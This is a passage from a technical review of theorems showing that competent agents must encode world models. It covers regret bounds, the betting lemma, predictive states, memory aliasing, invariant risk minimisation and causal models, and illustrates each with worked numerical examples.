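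The result holds for any reward that differs between at least two states, whether rewards are discounted, summed over a finite period or averaged over the long run, with a minor condition on one-step tasks. It assumes exact optimality, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how much a slightly worse policy would reveal. It also depends on the observer's uniform starting distribution, although any distribution that treats the actions alike would give the same figure. An observer who already expects that steering north moves a boat north would learn less from seeing the crew steer north.

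Writing the policy down as a list of twenty actions, one for each state, also takes 46 bits. Every bit of the list carries information about the environment, but the list doesn't predict what an untried action would do. Success at one task can therefore require a definite amount of information without requiring the ability to make such predictions.

### Models with gaps

Many real agents fall between these extremes because they are good at a variety of tasks, but not all tasks. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theorem to this case. An action is "afforded" in a state if taking it there does what the agent intends. For example, a robot can pick up a block when its gripper is next to the block and nothing is on top of it. The adapted theorem covers only afforded actions, so the result is a partial world model. It also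 allows the agent to exceed a regret limit ζ on some tasks, if the probability of doing so is less than δ.

Suppose the agent's regret, measured as a plain difference in success probability, exceeds 0.1 on at most a tenth of tasks. At depth 500, a recovered probability then has at most a 1.5 per cent chance of being off by more than about 0.045. At depth 50 the guarantee is much weaker, with up to a 19 per cent chance of an error above 0.18.

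These figures assume that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful in the cases that matter most. If the crew believe that the boat reaches harbour with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, they will switch at 6 successes out of ten instead of 8. This one false belief makes them bet wrongly at both k = 6 and k = 7, the goals that determine the estimate, and correctly everywhere else.

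Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models are useful. They used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot's actions in a task with three blocks. When they first restricted the search to afforded actions, it found a reward after an average of 2.75 simulations over four runs. Without the restriction, the search found none in four simulations. The result supports using partial models for planning, but it does not test the theorem, because the experimenters supplied descriptions of what the robot could do.

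In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that requiring uniform success is unrealistic. They prove that any suboptimal deterministic agent without memory will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small losses can compound. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as the best policy on each of 230 independent parts of a goal succeeds overall less than a tenth as often. The formula in Theorem 1 gives an error that goes to zero as depth grows if the failure rate stays fixed, but no imperfect agent of this kind can keep it fixed. The proof does not cover agents with memory, and an agent needs memory even to know which step of a long goal comes next.

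Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their goals ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. In n attempts, r + 1 successes are more likely than r when the probability of success is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). With ten attempts and a probability of 0.8, a perfect agent prefers eight successes to seven, because 0.8 is above 8/11, and prefers eight to nine, because 0.8 is below 9/11. These two choices place the probability between 0.727 and 0.818.

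For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, their bound is 0.043 at n = 51, less than half that of Richens and colleagues. At n = 501, their bound is 0.0325, almost the same as that of Richens and colleagues, because the part caused by the agent's failures does not shrink as the goals get deeper. The method also requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions to certify. It can therefore show where a known agent is reliable in a known environment, but it cannot discover an unknown environment.

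Outside the certified transitions, an agent's behaviour can mislead an observer. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different environment in which the same policy performs well on them. For example, the bets of the crew who switch at 6 would be perfect if the boat reached harbour with probability 0.6. An observer who sees only the bets and assumes that the crew are competent will infer the wrong probability. Theorem 1 avoids this problem because it assumes success in the actual environment, which someone has to verify separately. Richens and colleagues note that if the agent is nearly optimal only according to its own model, their procedure recovers that model, accurate or not. An agent may also plan badly with an accurate model, and an observer may not be able to distinguish this from a false belief by looking at its choices alone.

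### Are the diagnostic goals natural?

Harwood and colleagues consider the goals in Theorem 1 unnatural. A ferry company, for example, would be unlikely to ask its skippers to reach harbour at most seven times out of ten. The goals also test very little of what people usually mean by competence. Cifuentes points out that an agent can complete them by moving at random, because it will eventually return to the right state and take the right action. It only needs to know which opening bet to make. A deadline would change this, since the best bet would then also depend on how quickly the agent could return.

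A skipper who always takes the best route to each of forty ports may not know whether the channel works 70 or 80 per cent of the time. If every other route is much worse, the difference never affects a decision. This skipper could fail the betting goals despite navigating excellently. A harbour clerk with a table of past arrivals could place every bet correctly and then drift at random until the attempts were complete. Success requires a precise model because the task family includes the bets, and success at ordinary navigation would not imply success at them.

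However, choosing between two courses of action by their odds is a common problem. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or go and find an engineer. To choose well, it must compare the chance that a series of repairs will all succeed with the chance of finding an engineer. Each such choice constrains some combination of transition probabilities, and many different choices together could narrow those probabilities down considerably. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would be enough to recover the environment, but leave identifying them to future work. Until that is done, we can't tell from the theorem how much of a model an agent needs for a realistic range of work.

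A task family can also be broad because it includes changes to the environment itself. Richens and Everitt show in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that good performance across many such changes requires an approximate causal model.

### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this removes a main reason for avoiding models. In machine learning, a *model-free* method improves a policy directly from experience, without training a separate component to predict the next state. Theorem 1 does not show that such methods must fail, because an agent trained by one could still contain a model in the theorem's sense, just as a robot built on Brooks's principles could.

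The disagreement is partly about words. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes how a single system trained for conditional prediction can serve as both policy and world model, without a separate model. The paper by Richens and colleagues first appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The later title replaces "need" with "contain", which is closer to what the theorem proves, because the theorem is about information in the policy.

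The theorem shows that a model-free method cannot reach this level of performance without learning how the environment behaves. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 501 must have enough information to estimate a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.033. Getting that precision from experience alone typically takes a couple of hundred trials of the same action in the same state, unless the agent can generalise from similar situations. A designer may still prefer a model-free method because it is easier to train or needs less computation to run, but the agent will still need this information if it has to succeed at all of these goals.

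## Average performance, hidden states and the need for memory

The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to an agent that sees the state of its environment, never randomises and does well on every goal. Many trained systems violate at least one of these conditions, and Nayebi drops all three. The resulting theorems all rest on a short calculation about a single bet. They require limited regret only on average over a set of tests, allow random policies and extend to environments with hidden states.

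### The betting lemma

An agent must choose between two actions, left and right, which succeed with probabilities u_L and u_R. Suppose left is the better choice. If the agent goes right with probability w, it succeeds with probability u_L − w(u_L − u_R), while the best policy succeeds with probability u_L. The normalised regret is therefore

δ = w(u_L − u_R)/u_L.

In a bet on whether an event will happen, exactly one side wins, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The *margin* m is the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better side wins with probability ½ + m and the worse side with probability ½ − m. The difference is 2m, which gives

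δ = w × 2m/(½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the two sides win with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the margin m is 0.3 and the factor 4m/(1 + 2m) is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. An agent that takes the worse side 10 per cent of the time has a regret of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Calculated directly, its probability of winning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is 7.5 per cent below the best possible 0.8.

The lemma is more useful in reverse, because a measured regret then limits how often the agent can take the worse side. A regret of 0.075 on this bet means that the agent takes the worse side exactly one time in ten. If the sides win with probabilities 0.52 and 0.48, however, the factor is only about 0.077, and an agent could take the worse side 97 per cent of the time without exceeding that regret. Low regret therefore constrains an agent's behaviour on clear bets but hardly at all on close ones. Nayebi writes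 c(γ) for the factor at margin γ. Because the factor grows with the margin, an agent with regret δ takes the worse side with probability at most δ/c(γ) on any bet with a margin of at least γ.

### Average regret in a visible world

Nayebi's Theorem 1 uses the same fully visible environment and the same goals as Richens and colleagues. In these goals, a crew's first move commits them to "at most k" or "more than k" successes in n attempts. The theorem limits only the mean regret, δ̄, with equal weight on every transition and every threshold k from 0 to n.

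A randomized policy may never switch cleanly from one bet to the other, so the observer instead adds up, over all k, the probability that the agent bets on "more than k". For a perfect agent, this probability is 1 for every k below the median number of successes and 0 from the median upwards, so the sum equals the median. The observer then subtracts one half and divides by n to estimate the transition probability.

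An imperfect agent can distort the sum at two kinds of threshold. Near the median the bets are close, and regret barely limits what the agent does. With 100 attempts at a success probability of 0.8, the proof allows for at most 15 thresholds with a margin below 0.25. As n grows, their share of all thresholds shrinks like 1/√n. At the remaining thresholds the bets are clear, and the lemma limits the total probability of wrong bets to the total regret divided by c(γ). This part does not shrink relative to n, because each extra attempt also adds a threshold and so allows more total regret. On average over the transitions, the error of the estimate is at most

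t/√n + δ̄/c(γ), plus a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and γ can be any number between 0 and ½.

For an average regret of 0.05 and γ = 0.25, t/√n falls from 0.173 with 100 attempts to 0.017 with 10,000, but δ̄/c(γ) stays at 0.075, which sets a floor on the bound. Moving γ towards one half lowers this floor towards 0.05 but increases t, so it is worthwhile only for deep goals. No choice of γ brings the floor below the average regret. The worst-case bound has no such floor, and for a failure rate of 0.05 on every goal and a transition probability of 0.5, it falls from 0.051 with 100 attempts to 0.005 with 10,000.

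A better proof could not remove the floor. Suppose a crew believes that their boat reaches harbour with probability 0.75 when the true figure is 0.8. Over 10,000 attempts, they bet wrongly at the 500 thresholds from 7,500 to 7,999 and correctly at all the others. At nearly all of those 500, "more than k" is practically certain to win, so their regret is close to 1. Their average regret over all the thresholds for this transition is just under 0.05, and their belief is wrong by 0.05. With a million attempts, a twentieth of their bets would still be wrong. The worst-case theorem excludes this crew because it rules out near-total failure on even one goal.

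Equal weighting also weakens the guarantee in large environments. With 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. An agent that always bets on "at most k", as if every transition were impossible, is wrong on only about a twentieth of the goals, and on deep goals its average regret is at most about 0.05. An average regret of 0.05 is therefore no evidence of a model there. The guarantee is informative only when the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states.

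### Predictions in place of hidden states

When part of the state is hidden, an agent's bets may not isolate any single transition probability. Suppose fog hides which of two equally likely channels the boat is in, and the current carries it into one of them at random before each attempt. Steering north succeeds with probability 0.9 in one channel and 0.5 in the other, so the crew's chance on each attempt is 0.7. The chance would also be 0.7 if steering north succeeded with probability 0.7 in both channels. The crew see the same pattern of successes in both worlds, so a perfect bettor makes the same bets about successes, and an observer cannot recover the hidden probabilities from those bets.

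The bets can still reveal what the crew expect to see. Nayebi therefore replaces hidden states with predictions, an idea from earlier research on *predictive-state representations*, which describe a situation by the probabilities of future observations. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as "yes". For example, a test might be "Wait an hour, steer north, and see whether the harbour lights appear". The probability of a "yes" depends on the agent's *history*, which is all its past observations and actions. The agent's *predictive state* is the list of these probabilities for all the tests under consideration. Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate these probabilities.

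Each test becomes a bet in which the agent reports "yes" or "no", the environment then runs through the test's actions, and the agent succeeds if its report was right. The report does not affect what happens. Theorem 2 applies the betting lemma to these bets. If the average regret over histories and tests is δ̄, and a share s of the bets have a margin of at least γ, then the agent reports the worse answer on those bets with average probability at most δ̄/(s × c(γ)).

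With an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of at least 0.3 on 40 per cent of the bets, this limit is 0.02/(0.4 × 0.75), or about 0.067. If only 2 per cent of the bets were that clear, the formula would give 1.33, which would rule nothing out. Clear bets alone are not enough. If "yes" is almost certainly right on 99 tests in 100, an agent that always answers "yes" has an average regret of about 0.01 or less and needs no information. Nayebi therefore requires the evaluation to give real weight both to tests where "yes" is clearly better and to tests where "no" is. The good regulator theorem has no such condition, so a gate that had rusted shut could satisfy it.

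### From the better side to the probability

Theorem 2 shows that a competent agent usually picks the better side of a clear bet. Proposition 1 shows that in general we can't learn much more from such bets, even when the agent is perfect.

A lighthouse lamp illustrates the proof. The lamp shows either white or red all night, whatever the crew do. Before dusk, the probability of white is r, which is above one half. For any test about the night ahead, the correct answer is "yes" for a white night, a red night, both or neither. The best answer to give before dusk is "yes" exactly when "yes" would be correct for a white night. A crew who know r therefore answer every question the same way whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, although the predictive states differ. Nayebi's construction is an environment of this kind with four hidden states.

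Repeated attempts avoid this problem when the world's state is fully visible, but the crew cannot try again, because the lamp takes its colour only once and they cannot return to the hour before dusk.

Theorem 3 supplies the missing comparison from outside by replacing the answer "no" with a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. The agent should bet on the test if the test's probability is above λ and take the ticket otherwise. Similarly, a crew in fog should decide whether to turn left or hail a pilot based on the pilot's record. The observer offers K tickets, with winning probabilities spaced evenly from 1/(2K) to 1 − 1/(2K), and estimates the test's probability as the average rate at which the agent turns down the tickets.

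With ten tickets, λ runs from 0.05 to 0.95. If the lamp is white with probability 0.72, a perfect agent turns down the seven tickets up to 0.65 and takes the other three, so the estimate is 0.7. For an imperfect agent with an average regret of δ̄ over histories, tests and tickets, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). If δ̄ is 0.01 and K is 10, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error is at most 0.15.

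That guarantee is loose for such a low regret, because an agent that misjudges a probability loses little when the alternatives are nearly as good. An agent that puts the chance of white at 0.6 when it is 0.8 chooses wrongly only on the tickets at 0.65 and 0.75. It loses 0.15 on the first and 0.05 on the second, so its normalised regret averages 0.025 over the ten tickets. More tickets would hardly tighten the bound. With δ̄ at 0.01, it would still be 0.14 for an unlimited number. The average regret would have to be about 0.0012 or less to guarantee a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05 with a hundred tickets.

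This method recovers one prediction at a time. Theorem 4 gives conditions under which an observer can also recover the rule for updating predictions after each new action and observation. The rule must be linear, meaning that a fixed matrix for each action and observation converts the old list of predictions into the new one. The observer also needs as many histories as there are tests on the list, and the histories' lists of predictions must be linearly independent. The guarantee also requires very low average regret. With five tests, four actions and ten possible observations, it must be below about 0.00012 in the convenient case where each of the five histories makes a different test certain and the other four impossible. Nayebi expects the linear assumption to hold in restricted deployments that can be reset, and recommends the prediction-by-prediction method for open-ended ones.

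### The cost of forgetting

Unlike these results, Theorem 5 concerns what the agent stores. An agent's memory assigns a state to each history, and the agent can act on the past only through that state. *Aliasing* means giving two different histories the same memory state. Suppose the agent has aliased two histories that end in the same observation, and there is a test for which "yes" has probability at least ½ + γ after the first and at most ½ − γ after the second. The agent cannot tell the histories apart, so it answers "yes" with the same probability q after both. It therefore chooses the less likely answer with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which averages to one half. By the betting lemma, its average regret on that test is at least c(γ)/2. If a share A of the randomly chosen pairs and tests fits this description, the average regret over all of them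 is at least A × c(γ)/2.

A T-maze, a standard apparatus for testing animal memory, illustrates the calculation. A rat sees a light on the left or the right, each equally often, and the light is on the same side as the food 85 per cent of the time. The rat then walks down a corridor to a junction that looks the same in both cases. Half of all tests concern whether the food is on the left, and the light is irrelevant to the other half. The probability that the food is on the left is 0.85 after a left light and 0.15 after a right light, so the margin is 0.35 and c(0.35) = 1.4/1.7, or about 0.824. If each pair consists of one history with a left light and one with a right light, a memory that drops the light aliases every pair, and A is one half. The average regret is then at least 0.5 × 0.824/2, or about 0.21.

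We can confirm this with a rat that forgets the light. If it always goes left, its regret is zero after a left light. After a right light it finds the food with probability 0.15, when the best possible is 0.85, so its regret is 0.824. Its average regret is 0.41 on questions about the food and 0.21 on all tests. If it tosses a coin instead, it succeeds half the time after either light, and its regret on questions about the food is again 0.41. No strategy at the junction can lower that average for a rat that has forgotten the light.

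The floor depends on how reliable the light is and how often it matters. If the light were right only 55 per cent of the time, the floor would fall to 0.045. If the light were as reliable as before but only one test in twenty were about the food, the floor would be 0.021. An examiner who tolerated a regret of 0.05 would pass the forgetful rat in either case.

The theorem's guarantee also depends on how the examiner pairs the histories. If both members of each pair are drawn at random from all histories that end at the junction, half the pairs have the same light twice, and the theorem guarantees a regret of only 0.10, although the rat's actual regret is still 0.21. *Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) instead gives an exact formula for the least regret that a given memory allows. For each combination of memory state and test, the formula multiplies each history's weight by its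 factor from the betting lemma, then adds up the products separately for histories where "yes" is the better answer and histories where "no" is. The smaller total is the regret that no policy can avoid. In the T-maze, both totals are 0.25 × 0.824, or 0.206.

Any regret above that minimum comes from using the memory badly. A rat that remembers the light perfectly but goes to the worse side half the time has an average regret of 0.21, the same as a rat that has forgotten the light. Low regret therefore shows that the agent has kept the information, but an agent with high regret may have kept it too.

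Bennett applied this division to small networks that had to sort hidden states into two classes from sequences of eight observations. The unavoidable regret was 0.068 for a memory that held only the last observation and 0.003 for a small recurrent network, which updates an internal state as each observation arrives. In a network trained on whole sequences at once, the part of the regret due to aliasing fell from 0.112 to 0.003 in the first hundred rounds of training, while the part due to poor use of the memory fell only from 0.268 to 0.097. These figures depend on how Bennett divided the networks' continuous activations into bins to define memory states. In a related test, raising the number of bins per unit from 2 to 15 cut the measured regret due to aliasing from 0.0097 to 0.0001, because fewer histories then shared a memory state.

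The memory that Theorem 5 requires can be simpler than the name "belief state" might suggest. The rat needs to remember only which light it was, left or right. It does not need to store the figure 0.85, just as the two-line card for the foggy bays contained no probabilities.

The theorem also compares only histories that end in the same observation. A rat that kept to the left-hand wall after a left light would reach the junction with a different view and could act on that view alone. Its position would store the information, which fits Brooks's principle that the world can serve as its own model.

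### Goals about hidden states, and worlds that restart

Randomness can sometimes replace memory too. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes describes an environment in which an agent must take action a in one state and action b in the next to reach its goal, but the two states look identical. A deterministic agent without memory repeats the same action forever and never reaches the goal. An agent that picks actions at random is certain to reach it eventually, because there is no deadline. Randomness does not help the rat in the same way, since it has only one chance to choose at each junction.

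Cifuentes's theorem for hidden states relies on the same fact. It uses the goals of Richens and colleagues, stated in terms of the environment's true states. After the opening bet, an agent can complete these goals by moving at random, without using its observations, so the quality of those observations does not matter. The best possible chance of success on each bet is therefore the same as in a fully visible world, and an agent whose failure rate is below one half on every such goal reveals the true transition probabilities as accurately as before.

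The conclusion holds even if every state looks the same, which Cifuentes acknowledges is counterintuitive. An agent in that world could achieve a goal without being able to tell that it had. It also couldn't learn the transition probabilities from its observations, so the information would have to come from its designer, or from a trainer who could see the true states and reward it accordingly, as developers often can when they train agents in simulators. If the goals mentioned only observations, an agent in that world could be optimal while knowing nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves open how much an observer could recover from such goals in less extreme environments.

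Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume instead that the environment can restart. (A POMDP is a decision problem with hidden states.) After a reset, an observer can bring the agent back to the same history and probe it again. They show that an agent optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations.

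The lighthouse shows why restarting helps. If the same evening could be restarted ten times, a crew could bet on whether the lamp would be white more than seven times. The probability of this is 0.17 if r is 0.6 and 0.93 if r is 0.9, so a crew who knew r would bet differently in the two cases. The repeated evenings serve the same purpose as Nayebi's lottery tickets.

An exact history can take a very long time to recur. Suppose the boat is equally likely to be in either of two bays, and each glimpse of the shore shows rock with probability 0.6 in one and 0.4 in the other. A particular sequence of ten glimpses of rock and ten of sand turns up about once in 1.6 million episodes. But the order of the glimpses is irrelevant to which bay the crew are in, so any sequence with ten of each leaves them with the same belief, and such a sequence turns up about once in nine episodes. Goyal and Yadav also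 accept any history that leads to a belief *close* to the target. They find that this adds only a small, bounded error, while the number of episodes needed falls exponentially.

The two foggy worlds show what these assumptions make possible. In one world, steering north succeeds with probability 0.9 in one channel and 0.5 in the other. In the second world, it succeeds with probability 0.7 in both. Cifuentes's goals can separate the two worlds because a goal may specify attempts in a particular channel. However, the examiner must be able to see through the fog to judge whether the agent met each goal, and the agent must do reasonably well on every one. Goyal and Yadav's resets do not separate the worlds, since the crew's observations have the same probabilities in both, but an examiner who uses resets needs no access to hidden states. Their method assumes an optimal agent and an environment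 that can be restarted, such as a game or a simulator. Nayebi's tests need neither access to hidden states nor an optimal agent, but someone must choose the tests and offer lotteries with known odds, and the tests recover only the predictions they cover.

### Do the tests assume the conclusion?

Nayebi's tests require an agent to make predictions, so one could object that the theorems are circular. If an examiner asks an agent whether the harbour lights will appear after an hour's wait, and the agent usually gives the better answer, then it obviously has information about whether they will appear. But most work does not consist of answering such questions. A crew may be excellent at reaching harbour and very bad at forecasting. The theorems would then show only that agents that forecast well have the information they need to do so.

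The objection largely succeeds against Theorem 2. The theorem derives a high rate of correct predictive bets from low regret on those bets, and gives the exact relationship between the two. Theorem 3 shows more, because it recovers probabilities that the agent never reports, but it does not apply to an agent that is never asked to weigh an event against known odds.

Nayebi answers that the separate report is only a convenience, since any agent can commit internally to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. The T-maze supports this, because the rat doesn't have to report where the food is when turning left already amounts to a bet that the food is on the left. Whenever the better of two actions depends on a hidden fact, choosing between them works like a bet on that fact.

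The aliasing argument also holds when the two options are not opposite sides of one bet. Suppose a crew reads the tide table at breakfast and must choose at noon between a shallow channel and a longer route, when they can no longer check the table or see how deep the water is. The longer route gets them home in time with probability 0.6 whatever the tide. The channel does so with probability 0.9 at low tide and 0.2 at high tide, and the two tides are equally common. A crew that has forgotten the table does best by always taking the longer route. On low-tide days they succeed with probability 0.6 when 0.9 was possible, a regret of one third, and on high-tide days they have no regret, so their average regret is 0.17. A crew with a lower average must have kept some information about the tide, even though their task is only to get home and not to predict anything.

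This is the best reply to the charge of circularity, but it defends a narrower claim than that capable agents need a general world model. To choose well at noon, the crew must remember whether the tide was low, but they don't need to know that the channel succeeds with probability 0.9, or what would happen if they anchored halfway through it. Showing that they need any further prediction would require another decision that depends on it, often enough and by a large enough margin to affect the average. If the shallow channel were an option on only one day in fifty, and the tide table made no difference to the crew's performance on the other days, forgetting the tide would add only 0.003 to their average regret.

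## Two ways to be robust: adapting to a change or ignoring it

The tests so far have varied the agent's goals while its environment stayed the same. Environments change too, and people call an agent "robust" if it copes. The word covers two requirements. An agent meets a *floor requirement* if it scores at least a fixed amount in every environment. It meets a *regret requirement* if it scores nearly as well in each environment as the best policy for that environment. An agent can often meet a floor requirement by ignoring whatever changes, but it may have to track the change to meet a regret requirement.

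### One example, two requirements

Suppose an agent must guess a label from two features. The label is plus or minus with equal probability, and each feature is also plus or minus. Feature A matches the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. Feature B matches it 90 per cent of the time in environment 1 and 10 per cent in environment 2. The two features' errors are independent.

| Policy | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Worst normalised regret |
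|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 75% | 75% | 0.17 |
| Follow B | 90% | 10% | 0.89 |
| Follow B in environment 1, reverse it in environment 2 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

An agent that cannot tell the two environments apart cannot score above 75 per cent in both. If the environments are equally common, B is right half the time overall and carries no information about the label. The agent's best average score is therefore 75 per cent, which it gets by following A, and the lower of its two scores cannot exceed its average. Any rule that lets B overrule A has a lower average, so the agent must ignore B to score at least 75 per cent in both environments.

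Following A has a regret of 1 − 0.75/0.9, or 0.17, in both environments, so an examiner who tolerates a regret of 0.2 would pass it. If the examiner tolerates only 0.1, passing takes a score of 81 per cent in both environments, which no fixed rule achieves. To pass, the agent would have to change how it uses B when the environment changes. Requiring a score of at least 80 per cent would have the same effect. If B instead matched the label 76 per cent of the time in environment 1 and 24 per cent in environment 2, ignoring it would give a regret of only 0.013, and few examiners would fail the agent for that.

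A floor also depends on the hardest environment. If we add a third environment where no policy can score above 60 per cent, an agent that scores 60 per cent everywhere has the best possible floor. A regret requirement would still require that agent to score 90 per cent in the easier environments.

The agent may be able to work out for itself which environment it is in. If it sees the correct label after each guess, it can follow B when B matched the last label and reverse B when it didn't. After one example, its expected score on the next guess is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Without labels, it can check how often the features agree, which is 70 per cent of the time in environment 1 and 30 per cent in environment 2. If it counts agreements over 25 examples, it will identify the environment correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its expected score will be about 89 per cent.

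Both methods require memory. In Corollary 4, Nayebi applies the aliasing theorem to cases where the best bet on the same observation reverses between conditions, as it does between these two environments. Once the agent has seen both features, the better answer is right with probability at least 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.25. If the agent's average regret over pairs of histories from the two environments is 0.02, its memory can fail to distinguish the environments in at most 6 per cent of those pairs.

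### Ignoring what varies

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built an image-recognition task with nearly the same numbers. They labelled each handwritten digit 0 if it was below five and 1 otherwise, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test environment. The digit's shape corresponds to feature A and its colour to feature B.

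A network trained in the usual way, to minimise average error on the pooled training data, scored 87 per cent on that data and 17 per cent on the test data. A network that saw only greyscale images scored about 73 per cent on both.

Applying either requirement to the training environments alone would not have helped. A system that follows colour scores 80 and 90 per cent in those environments, compared with at most 75 per cent for one that follows shape, so it has the higher minimum score and no regret. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, minimising the worst error across training environments is equivalent to minimising a weighted average of the errors, which would also make the system rely on colour.

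Their alternative, *invariant risk minimisation*, uses the variation in the correlation's strength. It looks for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best in every training environment. The label matches the colour with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, so no single estimate based on colour is best in both. It matches the shape with probability 0.75 in both. The method therefore discards colour, on the assumption that a correlation that varies a little between training environments may vary much more elsewhere.

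Searching for such a representation directly is hard, so in practice the network minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ],

where Rᵉ is the error in environment e, Φ is the network's output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive if multiplying the output by a number w slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in some environment, which means that the network is underconfident or overconfident there. A network that trusts the colour with a confidence of 0.85 is overconfident in one training environment and underconfident in the other. With this penalty, the network scored 71 per cent in training and 67 per cent on the test.

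The method has a causal interpretation. In the coloured digits, the shape determines the label (apart from random flips), and the label determines the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all interventions that do not change the average relation between the label and its direct causes. A predictor is invariant across all these interventions only if it uses only the direct causes. To build one, a learner has to separate the label's causes from its effects, but it does not need to learn what the colour indicates in any particular environment.

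Their guarantee covers only linear problems with enough varied training environments. With ten inputs, for example, it needs about 7 environments if the representation keeps five independent combinations of the inputs, and about 19 if it keeps one. They could not prove a nonlinear version, although two environments were enough for the digits.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) showed that the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can miss simple invariances and sometimes generalises worse than ordinary training. For example, suppose feature A is right 90 per cent of the time, while feature B is right 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 75 per cent in the other. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, the invariant predictor outputs 0.8 in A's direction. Another predictor outputs 0.96 in A's direction when the features agree and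 0.29 when they disagree. This second predictor uses B, but its penalty is zero in both environments, and its training errors of 0.30 and 0.33 are below the invariant predictor's 0.36. If B later becomes right only 10 per cent of the time, the second predictor's error rises to 0.76 because its confidence is wrong, although it still makes the same yes-or-no guesses as the invariant predictor.

Later methods compare other quantities across environments, such as the variance of the error or the direction in which each environment's data would push the parameters. None has displaced ordinary training as the standard baseline. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports that ordinary training still generalises poorly when misleading correlations change, but that matching these directions across environments does not guarantee a low error in a new one. According to *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust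 Reasoning Distillation* (2026), which adapts the idea to language models that learn to reason from another model's output, researchers designed these methods mainly for classifying images and tables.

Arjovsky and colleagues give one reason why ordinary training often succeeds. When people label photographs by looking at them, the image nearly determines the label, and the relation between the two is stable. A network that learns this relation exactly has no error in any environment, so the two requirements coincide.

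### Keeping only what the task needs

The term *minimal sufficient representation* describes the result of ignoring what varies. A representation is sufficient for a task if decisions based on it can be as good as decisions based on the full input, and minimal if it keeps only the information needed for this. A minimal representation drops *nuisance variables*, which affect the input but do not help with the task, such as the thickness of a pen stroke when reading handwriting.

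Whether a variable is a nuisance depends on the task family. In both training environments of the coloured digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the minimal representation for guessing the label keeps colour and drops shape. For a single guess in an equal mixture of environments 1 and 2, B is useless and the minimal representation keeps only A. If the agent knows which environment it is in, it needs only B, reversed when necessary. A never changes its best guess, because B is more reliable even when the two disagree. The floor and regret requirements can therefore lead an agent to keep opposite features.

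This would change again if the agent had to know how likely its guess was to be right. In environment 1, B's answer is right with probability 0.96 if A agrees and 0.75 if A disagrees. An agent that has to compare its guess with a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.85 therefore needs both features.

In Nayebi's definition, a memory is minimal if it gives the same state to any two histories that call for the same clear bets on every test. An agent can have low regret even if its memory is not minimal and stores more than those bets require. Similarly, a network whose answers never depend on colour may still encode colour in its internal activations.

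### Adapting to an announced change

Richens and Everitt study the regret requirement. They describe the environment with a causal graph and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences.

Suppose a sluice upstream of a ferry is open with probability 0.3. The water at the ferry is high with probability 0.7 if the sluice is open and 0.2 if it is shut. The ferryman can see neither the sluice nor the water level. He can send a large boat, which earns 1 pound in high water and loses 1 pound in low water, or a small boat, which breaks even. On an ordinary day the water is high with probability 0.35, so he should send the small boat.

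A shift is an intervention on one or more variables. It can set a variable to a fixed value or transform it by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables. For example, environment 2 is environment 1 with B reversed. A shift can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent learns which shift has occurred and then chooses its policy.

Suppose engineers announce that they will shut the sluice with probability q, and otherwise dam the river so that the water at the ferry is high. The large boat's expected profit is −0.6 pounds if they shut the sluice and 1 pound if they dam the river, or 1 − 1.6q overall. A perfect ferryman therefore switches to the small boat at q = 0.625. An observer who knows what the boats earn, but nothing about the river, can calculate from this switching point that the water is high with probability 0.2 when the sluice is shut.

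In a similar mixture, the engineers either force the sluice open or drain the river. The ferryman switches boats at q = 0.714, so the observer can infer that the water is high with probability 0.7 when the sluice is open. The two probabilities differ, so the sluice must affect the water. From a mixture of ordinary and dammed days, the observer learns that the water is normally high with probability 0.35, which means the sluice is open with probability 0.3. The observer has recovered the whole graph from the ferryman's choice of boat. The dammed or drained river provides the known comparison, as Nayebi's lottery tickets did.

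Theorem 1 generalises this argument. In almost all environments, if an agent is optimal under every mixture of such interventions, its policies determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that directly or indirectly influence its reward. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, such as a variable that changes the spread of the rewards but never their average.

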